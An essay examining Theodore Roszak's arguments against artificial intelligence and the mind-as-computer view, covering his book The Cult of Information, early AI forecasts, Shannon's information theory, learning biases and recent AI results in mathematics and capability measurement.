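# Theodore Roszak's case against artificial intelligence and the view of the mind as a computer

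## Who was Roszak, and which claims about thinking machines did he attack?

Theodore Roszak (1933–2011) was an American historian and novelist who taught for most of his career at California State University, Hayward. His best-known book, *The Making of a Counter Culture* (1969), presented the youth movements of the 1960s as a revolt against technocracy, or rule by technical experts. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and a critic of Roszak, summed up its theme as "a technocracy dehumanizing society" in a draft review of Roszak's *The Cult of Information* (1986). Roszak had no technical background. "I am not a technician, an engineer, or a scientist," he told Judith Drake in *The Computer Trap*, an interview from the late 1980s. He came to the subject of computers through his novel *Bugs* (1981), and described *The Cult of Information* as more or less the nonfiction version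 of it.

The MIT researcher Marvin Minsky defined artificial intelligence (AI) as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Roszak objected partly to the theory of mind behind that science, which treats thinking as information processing. He was willing to call the theory a respectable hypothesis, as sensible as anything in Plato or Descartes. But he was angry that researchers, as he saw it, were presenting it as a proven fact, and that the public might therefore hand over medical, financial and military decisions to machines.

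### The book

Pantheon published the first edition of *The Cult of Information* in 1986 with the subtitle *The Folklore of Computers and the True Art of Thinking*. By "folklore" Roszak meant popular images, promises and predictions about computers, such as the idea that the computer is an evolving organism or can duplicate the human mind. He told Drake that much of this came from science fiction rather than from computer scientists. Roszak wrote about both what the public believed and what researchers themselves claimed, so readers need to distinguish the two.

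The second edition, from the University of California Press, had a more combative subtitle, which called the book *A Neo-Luddite Treatise* and listed artificial intelligence among its subjects. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.) The text was milder than the subtitle suggests. In the preface, quoted in Kairos' *The Cult of Information*, a review of this edition, Roszak disowned "doctrinaire technophobia" and called the computer "a valuable public servant." He worried that "the line that divides mind from machine is being blurred," above all in schools.

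Only part of the book concerns AI. In the contents list of Roszak's *The Cult of Information* (1994), the relevant chapters are these:

- Chapter 1, "Information, Please," has sections on the early computer UNIVAC, on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) and on "The Biocomputer."
- Chapter 5, "Of Ideas and Data," holds the distinction between ideas and information on which his philosophical argument rests.
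- Chapter 6, "Computers and Pure Reason," starts from Plato and ends with "The Fifth Generation ... and Beyond."
- Chapter 10, "In the Wrong Hands," deals with surveillance, polling, war and government by machine.
- Chapter 11, "Descartes's Angel," contains his reflections on "the true art of thinking."

The second edition added an introduction, "In Defense of the Naked Mind," with a section titled "How Artificial Can Intelligence Be?" The remaining chapters cover the computer industry, classrooms, hackers and libraries.

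### The mind as a program

Roszak opposed the view now called the computational theory of mind. It holds that thinking is computation, and that the mind is related to the brain roughly as a program is to a computer. The same program can run on machines made of different parts, provided each machine goes through the same steps. So if thinking is computation, nerve cells are one way to carry it out and silicon chips might be another. In his 1984 essay *Artificial Intelligence*, J. David Bolter described this as the idea that human beings are "nature's digital computers," and he thought it more compelling than anything AI programs could do in practice.

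The idea is older than computers. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that reason is "nothing but reckoning," and Leibniz hoped for an alphabet of human thoughts from which one could calculate conclusions. In the 1950s, people finally had machines on which to try it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, recount this history in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. By 1955, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, had concluded that the strings of ones and zeros in a computer could stand for anything, not only numbers. A programmer could use some strings to represent objects in the world and write rules for how those objects relate, and the machine could then work out further facts.

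Newell and Simon later generalized this into the physical symbol system hypothesis, the claim that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is any material device that stores symbols, combines them and transforms them by rules. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including the human brain, is such a device. "Sufficient" means that any such device, if it is large enough, can be organized to become generally intelligent. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a symbol machine might reason well even if human beings reason in some other way. Roszak rejected both claims. He denied that information processing is essentially what human minds do, and he called the project of building a machine to match them "a hopeless one."

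The research program that grew from the hypothesis is symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by written rules. A toy example, far simpler than any real medical program, gives the flavor. Suppose a programmer has talked to doctors and written down three rules:

1. IF the patient has a fever AND a stiff neck, THEN suspect meningitis.
2. IF meningitis is a suspect AND the spinal fluid contains bacteria, THEN conclude bacterial meningitis.
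3. IF the conclusion is bacterial meningitis AND the patient has no penicillin allergy, THEN suggest penicillin.

A doctor types in four facts: fever, stiff neck, bacteria in the spinal fluid, and no penicillin allergy. The program compares these with the IF part of each rule. At first only rule 1 fits, so the program adds "suspect meningitis" to its list of facts. Rule 2 then fits, and its conclusion triggers rule 3. The program outputs a diagnosis, a treatment, and a record of every step that led to them.

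If we replaced "fever" with P, "stiff neck" with Q and so on throughout, the program would run exactly as before, since it only checks whether one string of characters matches another. An adherent of the hypothesis can accept this, arguing that the doctor's brain also works by physical steps and that reasoning consists of the right pattern of steps. A skeptic will reply that only the doctors who wrote the rules understood anything.

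Programs like this, which apply rules gathered from human specialists to one narrow field, are called expert systems. Bolter describes real ones, far larger than the toy, that used hundreds or thousands of rules of thumb to diagnose patients, judge whether a rock formation was likely to hold oil, or identify organic compounds. In an interview with Creative Computing (1983), Simon called the medical program Caduceus "a pretty good diagnostician in internal medicine," good enough for a physician to consult on a difficult case.

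Symbolic AI had a rival from the start, the neural network. Instead of following rules written by hand, a neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells. Frank Rosenblatt had trained such a device, the perceptron, to sort patterns by 1956. But by 1970, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, this line of work had shrunk to "a few lonely, underfunded efforts" while the symbolic camp controlled the money, the journals and the graduate programs. David Rumelhart and James McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which helped revive neural network research, came out in 1986, the same year as Roszak's first edition. The AI he set out to attack was therefore mostly symbolic. But neural networks also compute, so the failure of symbolic AI would not by itself refute the computational theory of mind.

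### What the researchers had built and what they promised

The early optimism had some basis. By 1956 Newell and Simon had a program that solved simple puzzles and proved theorems in elementary logic. Their General Problem Solver used means-end analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal and then applies whatever available operation reduces the difference. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, at MIT, could obey typed English commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. By 1984, Bolter reported, programs played checkers and backgammon about as well as any human and could beat any amateur at chess. But he also reported that no program could do more than "parody" understanding speech or reading a newspaper, though many laymen believed computers could already do these things.

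The most famous forecast comes from a speech Simon gave on November 14, 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The text appeared early the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon announced that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and that create," and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who have written on Simon's place in psychology, quote another of his ten-year forecasts, which applied the computational theory of mind to psychology by predicting that most theories in the field would take the form of computer programs or of statements about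 them.

Simon's other much-quoted line is in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), where he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many such forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, dates the remark to 1960 and thinks people exaggerate it. In context, Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with people face to face. But he did not limit his technical claim about what machines would be able to do. Comparative advantage is about who should do which job most economically, and people can have it even where machines are able to do every job.

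Minsky was more guarded at first, saying in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. By 1967 he was more confident, writing in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved."

The boldest prediction is also the least reliably sourced. Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in *Life* magazine of November 20, 1970, about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Colleagues Darrach consulted supposedly found this a little wishful and asked for fifteen. Minsky disputed the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up" in an interview. Muehlhauser gives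 good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, yet Darrach described following the machine down a corridor. The article also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald."

Minsky disowned the forecast attributed to him in *Life*, so it ought to be dropped from the case against AI, though this weakens Roszak's argument. Roszak complained to Drake that AI people were presenting it as proven that computers would be smarter than human beings "within three or five years." No other well-known forecast has a horizon anywhere near that short.

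Simon and Minsky did not speak for everybody. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which Muehlhauser also reports, about 27 percent expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than fifty. By the mid-1970s most researchers had grown wary of predicting such dates. Minsky himself told a reporter in 1982 that AI was "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken.

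### The boom of the 1980s

When Roszak was writing, though, AI was booming again, this time as a business. The first commercially successful expert system, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont soon had a hundred expert systems in use and five hundred in development. In Muehlhauser's reading, this second wave of enthusiasm was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks, and few experts still predicted a machine with the full range of human intelligence.

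In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan by its Ministry of International Trade and Industry and major electronics firms to build intelligent computers. The project was meant to combine a programming language suited to logic with hardware that could carry out many steps at once, so that a machine could draw inferences very quickly from masses of stored knowledge. American companies responded by forming a research consortium. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded two companies selling AI software, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck urged a far bigger effort in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). Its jacket advertised machines that "can reason, draw conclusions, make judgments" and understand speech. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and critic of AI, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books. He compared the jacket's promise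 with the Pittsburgh speech and observed that, by Simon and Newell's standards of a quarter century earlier, not much remained to be done.

Weizenbaum also examined who funded the research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had spent around $500 million on computer research, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves quoted an official who offered to fund an American Fifth Generation project in return for "a good defense application." Roszak's first edition also attacked the flow of military and industrial funds into AI and cognitive psychology, according to the Publishers Weekly review, *Cult of Information*. His chief example when he spoke to Drake was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against nuclear missiles, which he expected to cost one or two trillion dollars. He said that artificial intelligence was at the heart of it, and that researchers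 were telling Americans a weapon system could make instantaneous judgments about war and peace. He said that promising this "on the basis of so little performance" was "almost a criminal act."

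## Why did Roszak deny that thinking is information processing?

When Roszak was young, he told Drake, information had "a modest definition." It meant facts and figures that come in separate bundles and answer specific questions, such as a telephone number or the cheapest flight from Toronto to New Orleans. Roszak was happy to leave both to a computer, but he objected to the claim that this kind of work could develop into interpretation, judgment and wisdom.

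His argument, which he develops mainly in chapter 5, *Of Ideas and Data*, comes down to four steps:

1. The mind thinks with ideas, not with information.
2. Ideas do not come from information. They come first, because they "define, contain, and eventually produce information" (p. 88 of the 1994 edition).
3. Computers handle only information.
4. So computers do not think, and the theory that thinking is information processing is false.

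Roszak's example to Drake was the idea that all men are created equal, which he said is "certainly not based upon research." The signers of the Declaration of Independence called the idea self-evident, and it is hard to see what research could establish it. A survey of strength, wealth or schooling would find people unequal on every measure, but nobody who held the idea would drop it because of the results, since it concerns how people ought to treat one another.

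But the idea does lead to information. Someone who believes it may ask how many adults cannot vote, or whether courts sentence the poor more harshly than the rich for the same crime, and clerks can then count. "Every fact grows from an idea," Roszak wrote, in a passage that Oldmeadow (1992), in *Computer Technology*, quotes from p. 126 of the British paperback. Two pages later Roszak put it more bluntly: "no ideas, no information." A fact answers a question, and people can ask the question only after some idea has made a part of the world seem important.

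### Master ideas and the evidence for them

Roszak called the large moral, religious and philosophical ideas on which a culture rests "master ideas," and said that they are "based on no information." His British publisher, summarizing Roszak, wrote that our beliefs in equality, justice and God "are not computable," and that computers cannot develop master ideas or great scientific theories, or even refute bad ideas.

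In April 1986 the reviewer for Kirkus Reviews asked whether Roszak could really mean this, since two of his own master ideas seemed to be counterexamples. "Man is a rational animal" came down from the ancient philosopher Porphyry, who, according to the reviewer, drew it from observed data. "Jesus died for our sins" rests on information in a scriptural text.

The objection does show that the words "no information" are wrong. Someone who had never met a human being could not have concluded that humans are rational, and most Christians learned about the crucifixion from a book or from someone who had read one. But observation alone doesn't establish either idea. Humans also laugh, cook and trade, and no list of these habits shows that reason is the one that defines us. A witness in Jerusalem could have seen a man die on a cross without seeing that he died for anybody's sins. So Roszak could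 make a weaker claim, that master ideas go beyond the information people have when they form them. This claim is much easier to defend, but it makes master ideas less special, because scientific theories go beyond their evidence too.

Roszak did allow, on the same p. 88, that information may "illustrate or decorate" an idea, and may help call an idea into question when it works "under the guidance of a contrasting idea." Astronomers knew from 1859, for example, that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and for decades some searched for an unseen planet that would explain it. The shift became strong evidence against Newton's theory only in 1915, when Einstein had a rival theory that accounted for it. Roszak's account of how facts and ideas interact seems right here, but it describes scientific reasoning in general, and nothing in it yet rules out a machine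 that compares rival theories.

### Experience, memory and insight

Roszak also feared that the computer was "cheapening our conception of experience, memory, and insight" (MIT Technology Review, *Information*, 1999). In the preface to the second edition, he complained that people were treating data storage as a model of human memory and logical procedures as a model of human reasoning, and he called the results "low grade mechanical counterfeits" (p. xv).

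An ordinary computer returns a stored item exactly as it went in. Oldmeadow, who follows Roszak closely, writes that human memory "represses, distorts, projects, embellishes," and he thinks ideas come from this mixing of memory with feeling and imagination. On insight, *The Informational Sublime* (Iliadis, 2014) quotes Roszak's view that progress depends on the mind's capacity "to create beyond what it intends, beyond what it can foresee."

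The contrast holds for the computers of 1986, which stored each item in its own place, and it is a good reason to be careful with the word "memory." But it doesn't separate minds from computation in general. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same shared connections, so learning one thing can distort another. Language models, which are neural networks trained on text, often reproduce what they have learned with errors and invented details. This isn't imagination, but it shows that a computer's memory can also be unreliable and reconstructive.

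### The attack on empiricism

Roszak traced the idea that thinking is information processing to an old philosophical mistake, the empiricist belief that the mind builds its ideas out of data. He put much of the blame on Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who tried to reform scientific method in the 1620s. Bacon did hope that the mind would be guided at every step and "the business be done as if by machinery." Roszak had already quoted those words against him in an earlier book.

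The philosopher Gareth Southwell, in an otherwise friendly review of Roszak, thinks this is unfair. Bacon wanted large collections of observations in order to train induction, the power to find patterns and draw general conclusions, because he thought people jumped to conclusions too soon. Southwell is right, since Bacon himself compared people who merely collect facts to ants, and preferred the bee, which gathers material and then transforms it.

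Roszak attacked a view that people did hold, though he was wrong to attribute it to Bacon, and research on machine learning gives him some unexpected support. Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms are edible from three yes-or-no features: a red cap, a ring on the stem and white spores. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of mushroom. A rule labels each kind edible or poisonous, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the program is given the correct labels for five kinds, three kinds remain unseen, and 2³ = 8 rules still fit the data. For any unseen kind, four of those rules label it edible and four label it poisonous. The data therefore give no guidance about the unseen kinds, and a thousand more mushrooms of the same five kinds would not help.

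To make a guess, the program has to prefer some rules to others for a reason it did not get from these examples. It might favor rules that mention the fewest features. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point in general terms in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), which uses "bias" to mean any basis other than fit with the data for choosing one generalization over another. Designers of image-recognition networks, for instance, often build in the assumption that a shape is the same wherever it appears in the picture.

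So pure empiricism fails for machines as well as for people, and Roszak was right that something has to come before the data. But his argument also required that this be something no computer could have, and a programmer can write a preference for simple rules in a few lines. A defender of Roszak might answer that the idea then belongs to the programmer rather than the machine, which is true of the mushroom program. But people also get their starting assumptions from elsewhere, first from evolution and later from parents and teachers, and we don't usually say that they are therefore not thinking.

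### What happened to the word "information"

Roszak thought that bad philosophy had spread partly because the word "information" had changed its meaning. It used to refer to something humble, the business of clerks. By the 1980s, he told Drake, it had become a "titanic concept" covering all the powers of the mind. "Words that come to mean everything may finally come to mean nothing," he wrote (p. 10), and he thought their emptiness let people fill them with glamour.

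He connected this change with Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory. In Shannon's usage, Roszak wrote, "even gibberish might be 'information' if somebody cared to transmit it." Crawford (2024), in *What is "information"?*, quotes the remark approvingly and argues that Shannon's choice of word has caused confusion ever since, so people now have to make an extra effort to keep meaning in mind.

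In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wanted to know how much a telephone or telegraph line could carry. The system has to work for every message a customer might send, so the engineer needs to know how many messages are possible and how likely each one is. If a source chooses among M equally likely messages, each choice produces log₂ M bits of information. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, so reporting one toss takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, so reporting them all takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

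When some messages are likelier than others, the general formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of message i, the sign Σ means "add up over all the possible messages," and H is the average information per message. Take a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Then H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), which is about 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. A report on the bent coin is worth less than half as much as a report on the fair one, because the listener could usually have guessed the result. A coin with two heads gives zero bits.

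The formula doesn't depend on what a message means. Suppose two telegraph clerks agree that only two messages are possible, "The war is over" and "XFOML RXKH," and that both are equally likely. Whichever one arrives carries exactly one bit. Warren Weaver, whose introduction to the book version explained the theory to general readers, wrote that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

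By Shannon's measure, a page of random letters holds more information than a page of Shakespeare. Shannon printed strings made by choosing each character at random from the 26 letters and the space. Each character in these strings carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, the most that 27 symbols allow. English carries fewer bits per character because E is more common than Q and TH is more common than XP, so a reader can partly guess what comes next.

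John McCarthy disagreed with at least part of Roszak's account. In his notes for a review of the book, he called a passage on p. 14 a "fantasy" about Shannon's use of the word, but gave no reason. Shannon's text supports Roszak on the point about gibberish. In its second paragraph, Shannon says that messages frequently have meaning, but that the semantic aspects are "irrelevant to the engineering problem."

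McCarthy would have had a better case against the idea that Shannon started the trouble. Engineers were already using "information" in a technical sense in 1928, twenty years before Shannon's paper, when Ralph Hartley published *Transmission of Information*, which Shannon cited. Shannon also limited his claim to engineering, and Weaver warned readers not to confuse information with meaning. In 1956 Shannon published an editorial, *The Bandwagon*, cautioning other fields against applying his theory too eagerly. If people did come to think of a mind as something that processes bits, they were ignoring Shannon's warning.

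This does little to support Roszak's main argument. Shannon's measure does not depend on what a message means, but the message can still have meaning, just as a letter's weight does not depend on what is written in it. The computational theory of mind is also a claim about the steps a system goes through, and counting bits does not describe those steps.

### Do computers handle only facts?

The weakest step in the argument is the premise that computers handle only information. This is false if "information" means separate facts and figures, as it does for Roszak. A medical program may contain the rule "IF fever AND stiff neck, THEN suspect meningitis", which is not a fact about a patient but an instruction for using such facts. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver worked from a goal, which is not a fact either.

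Marvin Minsky had gone further in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), twelve years before Roszak's book, when he proposed that a mind or a program stores its knowledge in "frames," structures that represent familiar kinds of situation. A frame for a child's birthday party has slots for the host, the guests, the food and the present. Some slots come with default values, such as cake, which the program uses until it receives different information. Others carry conditions, such as that the host should like the present.

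Minsky discussed a story in which Jane, invited to Jack's party, wonders whether he would like a kite. The story never mentions a present, but any reader knows that the kite is one. A program with the party frame could work this out too, by searching for something to fill the frame's empty slot for a present that the host would like. Roszak wrote that an idea isolates some portion of the world, makes it important, focuses attention and prompts inquiry. In a small way the frame does each of these things, and an empty slot works much like a question. But a person wrote the frame, and a program that has only this frame cannot wonder whether birthdays are worth celebrating.

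Roszak could widen his definition of information to include anything a computer can store, such as rules, goals and frames. Computers would then handle only information by definition, but he would need a new argument that ideas are not information. His example of equality shows that no collection of facts and figures establishes the idea, but this doesn't rule out a computer representing it. His conclusion doesn't follow because the argument depends on the narrow meaning of "information" for minds and the wide meaning for machines.

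He also told Drake that "thinking is learning how to manipulate ideas," by which he meant comparing, contrasting and distinguishing them. A believer in the computational theory could accept that sentence and add that a program can manipulate ideas.

Roszak argued that only a living mind can interpret, just as only a living body can give birth (p. 154). But birth is by definition something that happens to organisms, while whether interpretation also requires an organism is in dispute. By comparing the two, Roszak assumed what he needed to show.

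### Have machines produced ideas?

In 1986 the question was mostly hypothetical, but it no longer is, at least in mathematics. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...", which refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for years.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The familiar methods take roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent 2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the supposed barrier for it was n³. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about one percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. But researchers had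 argued that many other problems were hard by showing that a fast solution to them would break one of these two barriers, and those arguments now rest on a false assumption.

Vassilevska Williams wrote, in a note on the write-up from the same month, that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

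These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that computers cannot develop great theories or refute bad ideas. Experts believed the 3SUM hypothesis, and a machine found the argument that overturned it. The two authors improved the proof, but that does not make the discovery theirs, since mathematicians routinely tidy up one another's proofs without taking the credit.

Roszak could still have pointed out that people posed all of these problems and decided that they mattered, which on his account is the most important work an idea does. He could also have pointed out that the models trained on human writing, which is full of other people's ideas, rather than on bare facts and figures, so their success does not vindicate the empiricism he attacked. But this second answer weakens his own case, because if a machine can pick up ideas from text and use them to reach new ones, then computers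 handle more than information in his sense.

A theorem is also very different from a master idea such as the claim that all men are created equal. Anyone with enough training, or a proof-checking program, can test whether a proof is correct, but there is no such test for the claim about equality. According to Publishers Weekly, Roszak held that ideas have living meanings and produce convictions, which machines will never have. Producing an idea, understanding it and being convinced by it are different things. Any printer can produce the sentence about equality without understanding it. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted it for the Declaration, surely understood it, but he went on owning slaves, which suggests that understanding an idea doesn't guarantee conviction.

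The mathematical results show that machines can produce new ideas. They are also some evidence of understanding, if understanding means being able to use an idea to solve a problem nobody has solved before. They will not persuade someone who thinks, as the philosopher John Searle did, that understanding also requires the symbols to mean something to the machine. They show almost nothing about conviction, because a proof is correct whether or not its author believes it. Roszak may have been right that machines have no convictions, but a machine without them can still solve problems that defeated human mathematicians. He had called the project of matching the human mind hopeless because he thought information processing could never reach that level of thought.

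## Was he right to call AI's promises close to fraudulent?

"This field is very close to being utterly fraudulent," Roszak told Drake around 1987. He meant the field's promises, not the hypothesis behind them. He said AI researchers had been claiming for more than thirty years that a machine would soon do everything the human mind can do, and he called their latest forecasts "straightforward, commercial hype."

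Someone can think a hypothesis worth testing and still condemn people who sell it as proven. The founders of AI were careful about this on paper. Their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name, described the claim that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence as a "conjecture". The linguist Emily M. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this word let the proposers avoid supporting the claim, and that they then went on as if it were true. Her criticism is close to Roszak's, although anyone who asks for research money has to assume that the research might work.

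It is harder to see how "hopeless" fits in. A person can respect a hypothesis and still believe it is false, as most philosophers do with Descartes's view that the mind is a separate substance from the body. But Roszak told Drake that researchers had failed to deliver because the project was hopeless, and thirty years of failure is weak evidence for that. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903. Roszak's other argument, that computers handle only information, doesn't establish that the project was hopeless either. So he was presenting an open question as settled, which is something like what he accused the researchers of doing.

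A false forecast is also not fraud unless the speaker knows it is false or doesn't care. Simon seems to have believed his predictions, since he gave them a ten-year deadline and announced them to a room full of specialists. "Hype" is a fair word for much of what Roszak had in mind, but to call it "fraudulent" he would need evidence about what people privately thought, and he offered none.

### Who stood to gain

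Roszak did offer a motive. He told Drake that computers were merchandise and that the industry would sell them any way it could. By giving academics free equipment or signing them up to "co-development contracts," he said, it was "buying off their potential opposition." Many universities had come to believe they could not be great without a campus-wide network and a computer on every professor's desk. Roszak thought the people who ought to be critical about the meaning of thought were taking bribes to be less critical.

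The book named other beneficiaries too. In *Sammelrezension*, the German reviewer Heinz Steinberg (1987) mentions opinion pollsters such as Richard Wirthlin, whose computer analyses helped make Ronald Reagan president, and governments, which could now deceive the public by flooding it with more information than it could take in.

Many people therefore had a reason to exaggerate, but that doesn't show that the money changed what any particular researcher said. Some academics clearly did not keep quiet. Joseph Weizenbaum published his attacks on AI while he was a professor at MIT, which received a great deal of the Pentagon's computing money.

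Roszak's best example was the Strategic Defense Initiative. A missile shield would have had only minutes to tell warheads from decoys and fire at the warheads, so software would have had to make most of the decisions. Roszak warned that the consequences of this "academic deception" could be "absolutely fatal."

The computer scientist David Parnas had already reached a similar conclusion on firmer grounds. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the project's battle software. He argued that nobody could ever trust such a program, because its programmers could not know what an attacker would send, and nobody could test the whole system before the one occasion on which it had to work. This objection would hold even if machines could think. Nobody had built the shield by 1993, when the Clinton administration replaced the project with a more modest one.

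### A cult, or some fads?

In the spring of 1986, John McCarthy, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, agreed to review Roszak's book for $150. In his first notes, dated April 30 and headed *Review of his The Cult of Information*, he began by granting that there is a cult of information. He wrote that the interesting question was whether Roszak "has discovered it or whether he has invented it."

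By May 20 McCarthy had moved toward the second answer. In the longer draft of *Review of his The Cult of Information*, he conceded that some of the complaints seemed fair even to a "rabid" AI enthusiast like himself, and that Roszak "correctly finds much exaggeration" in talk about personal computers, computer literacy and the information society. But a cult has an organization and a leader, and McCarthy saw only "a bunch of fads and the usual hype of advertisers abetted by enthusiasts." He also noted that Roszak "doesn't realize that the hucksters are also running around in circles."

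McCarthy's remark about hucksters is his best reply to the charge of fraud, since people who have fooled themselves are not lying. It also fits one of Roszak's wilder examples. In his essay *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, Roszak quoted Robert Jastrow, a NASA astronomer who looked forward to humans becoming "a race of immortals" with computerized minds, though he was not selling any technology for this.

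McCarthy's objection to the word "cult" is weaker. Roszak was describing an attitude, and people can revere something without having a leader. In the 1994 preface, Roszak compared the words "information" and "Information Age" to relics of the True Cross in the Middle Ages, "emblems of salvation" (p. xiv). McCarthy included some good evidence for this in his own draft, where he quoted Paul Kalaghan, dean of computer science at Northeastern University, as saying that becoming computer literate was a chance to spend one's life "working with devices smarter than you are." No such devices existed in 1986, and Kalaghan's job put him in a position to know that.

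The draft ends with that quotation. McCarthy had listed "is AI possible" as a question to discuss, but he never got to it, so the draft contains no answer to Roszak's argument against AI.

Steinberg was much more favorable. He was annoyed that the German publisher had retitled the book *Der Verlust des Denkens* ("The Loss of Thinking"), because the title made Roszak look like a pessimist who blamed the computer for everything. According to Steinberg, Roszak admired the computer as a magnificent product of human imagination and opposed only the cult around it. The 1994 preface supports this reading, since Roszak professed a "healthy respect" for computers and aimed his criticism at inflated claims and "morally questionable uses of computer power." But the distinction fits computers in general better than it fits AI. Roszak welcomed computers in public libraries, but he rejected the AI project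 itself as well as its publicity.

### What became of the forecasts

The early forecasts missed their dates, most of them by a long way. Simon had expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. Simon had also expected machines to be capable of any work a man can do by 1985, but nothing close to that existed by then. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the reasoning, conversing machines that its admirers had advertised. Roszak was clearly right in 1987 that computers would not be smarter than people within five years.

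But recent results also count against "hopeless". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour for the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

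Benchmark scores can overstate how well AI does real work, which is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. The measure is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend METR's curve, but it doesn't help Roszak much, since even the lower figures describe machines doing research work.

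Roszak could reply that these are still narrow jobs. But he told Drake that information processing could never lead to "producing knowledge", and machines have now done that, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show. Nobody has yet built a machine that does everything a mind can do, and it might still prove impossible, but the project has come too far to be called "hopeless".

### Cutting the task down to size

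Roszak had another worry that better machines do not remove. Drake asked him how computers could be a threat if they were so limited. He answered that the danger was that "we may redesign the tasks of the human mind" until computers could do them, not that computers would imitate the mind. People would take a job that calls for judgment, reduce it to the part a machine can handle, and tell the public that this was adequate.

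He thought it had already happened in finance, where "very rigid computer programs" were making decisions that called for a mature view of the economy. He put more weight on this in the second edition. The introduction has about five pages on "The Advent of the Money Machine" and about four on AI, in "How Artificial Can Intelligence Be?", but only two on "The End of the War Machine?" The University of California Press also highlighted the disruptive role of computers in international finance in its description of the revised book.

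Portfolio insurance, a method many funds used in the 1980s to limit their losses, shows what he was worried about. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million wants never to fall below $90 million. The difference between the two, $10 million, is its cushion. The rule is to keep five times the cushion in shares and the rest in cash, so the fund starts with $50 million in shares. Suppose share prices then fall by 10 percent:

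- The shares are now worth $45 million and the whole fund $95 million.
- The cushion has shrunk to $5 million, so the rule allows only $25 million in shares.
- The fund therefore sells $20 million worth.

The rule takes no account of why prices fell. If many funds follow it, their sales push prices down further, which triggers more sales. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index lost more than 22 percent, and a presidential commission partly blamed mechanical selling by funds with portfolio insurance. So Roszak had a point, since these funds sold when prices dropped without considering what the companies were worth. But markets also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used the method, so it can't have been the whole cause. The method also had little to do with AI, since a clerk with a pocket calculator could have applied the same rule.

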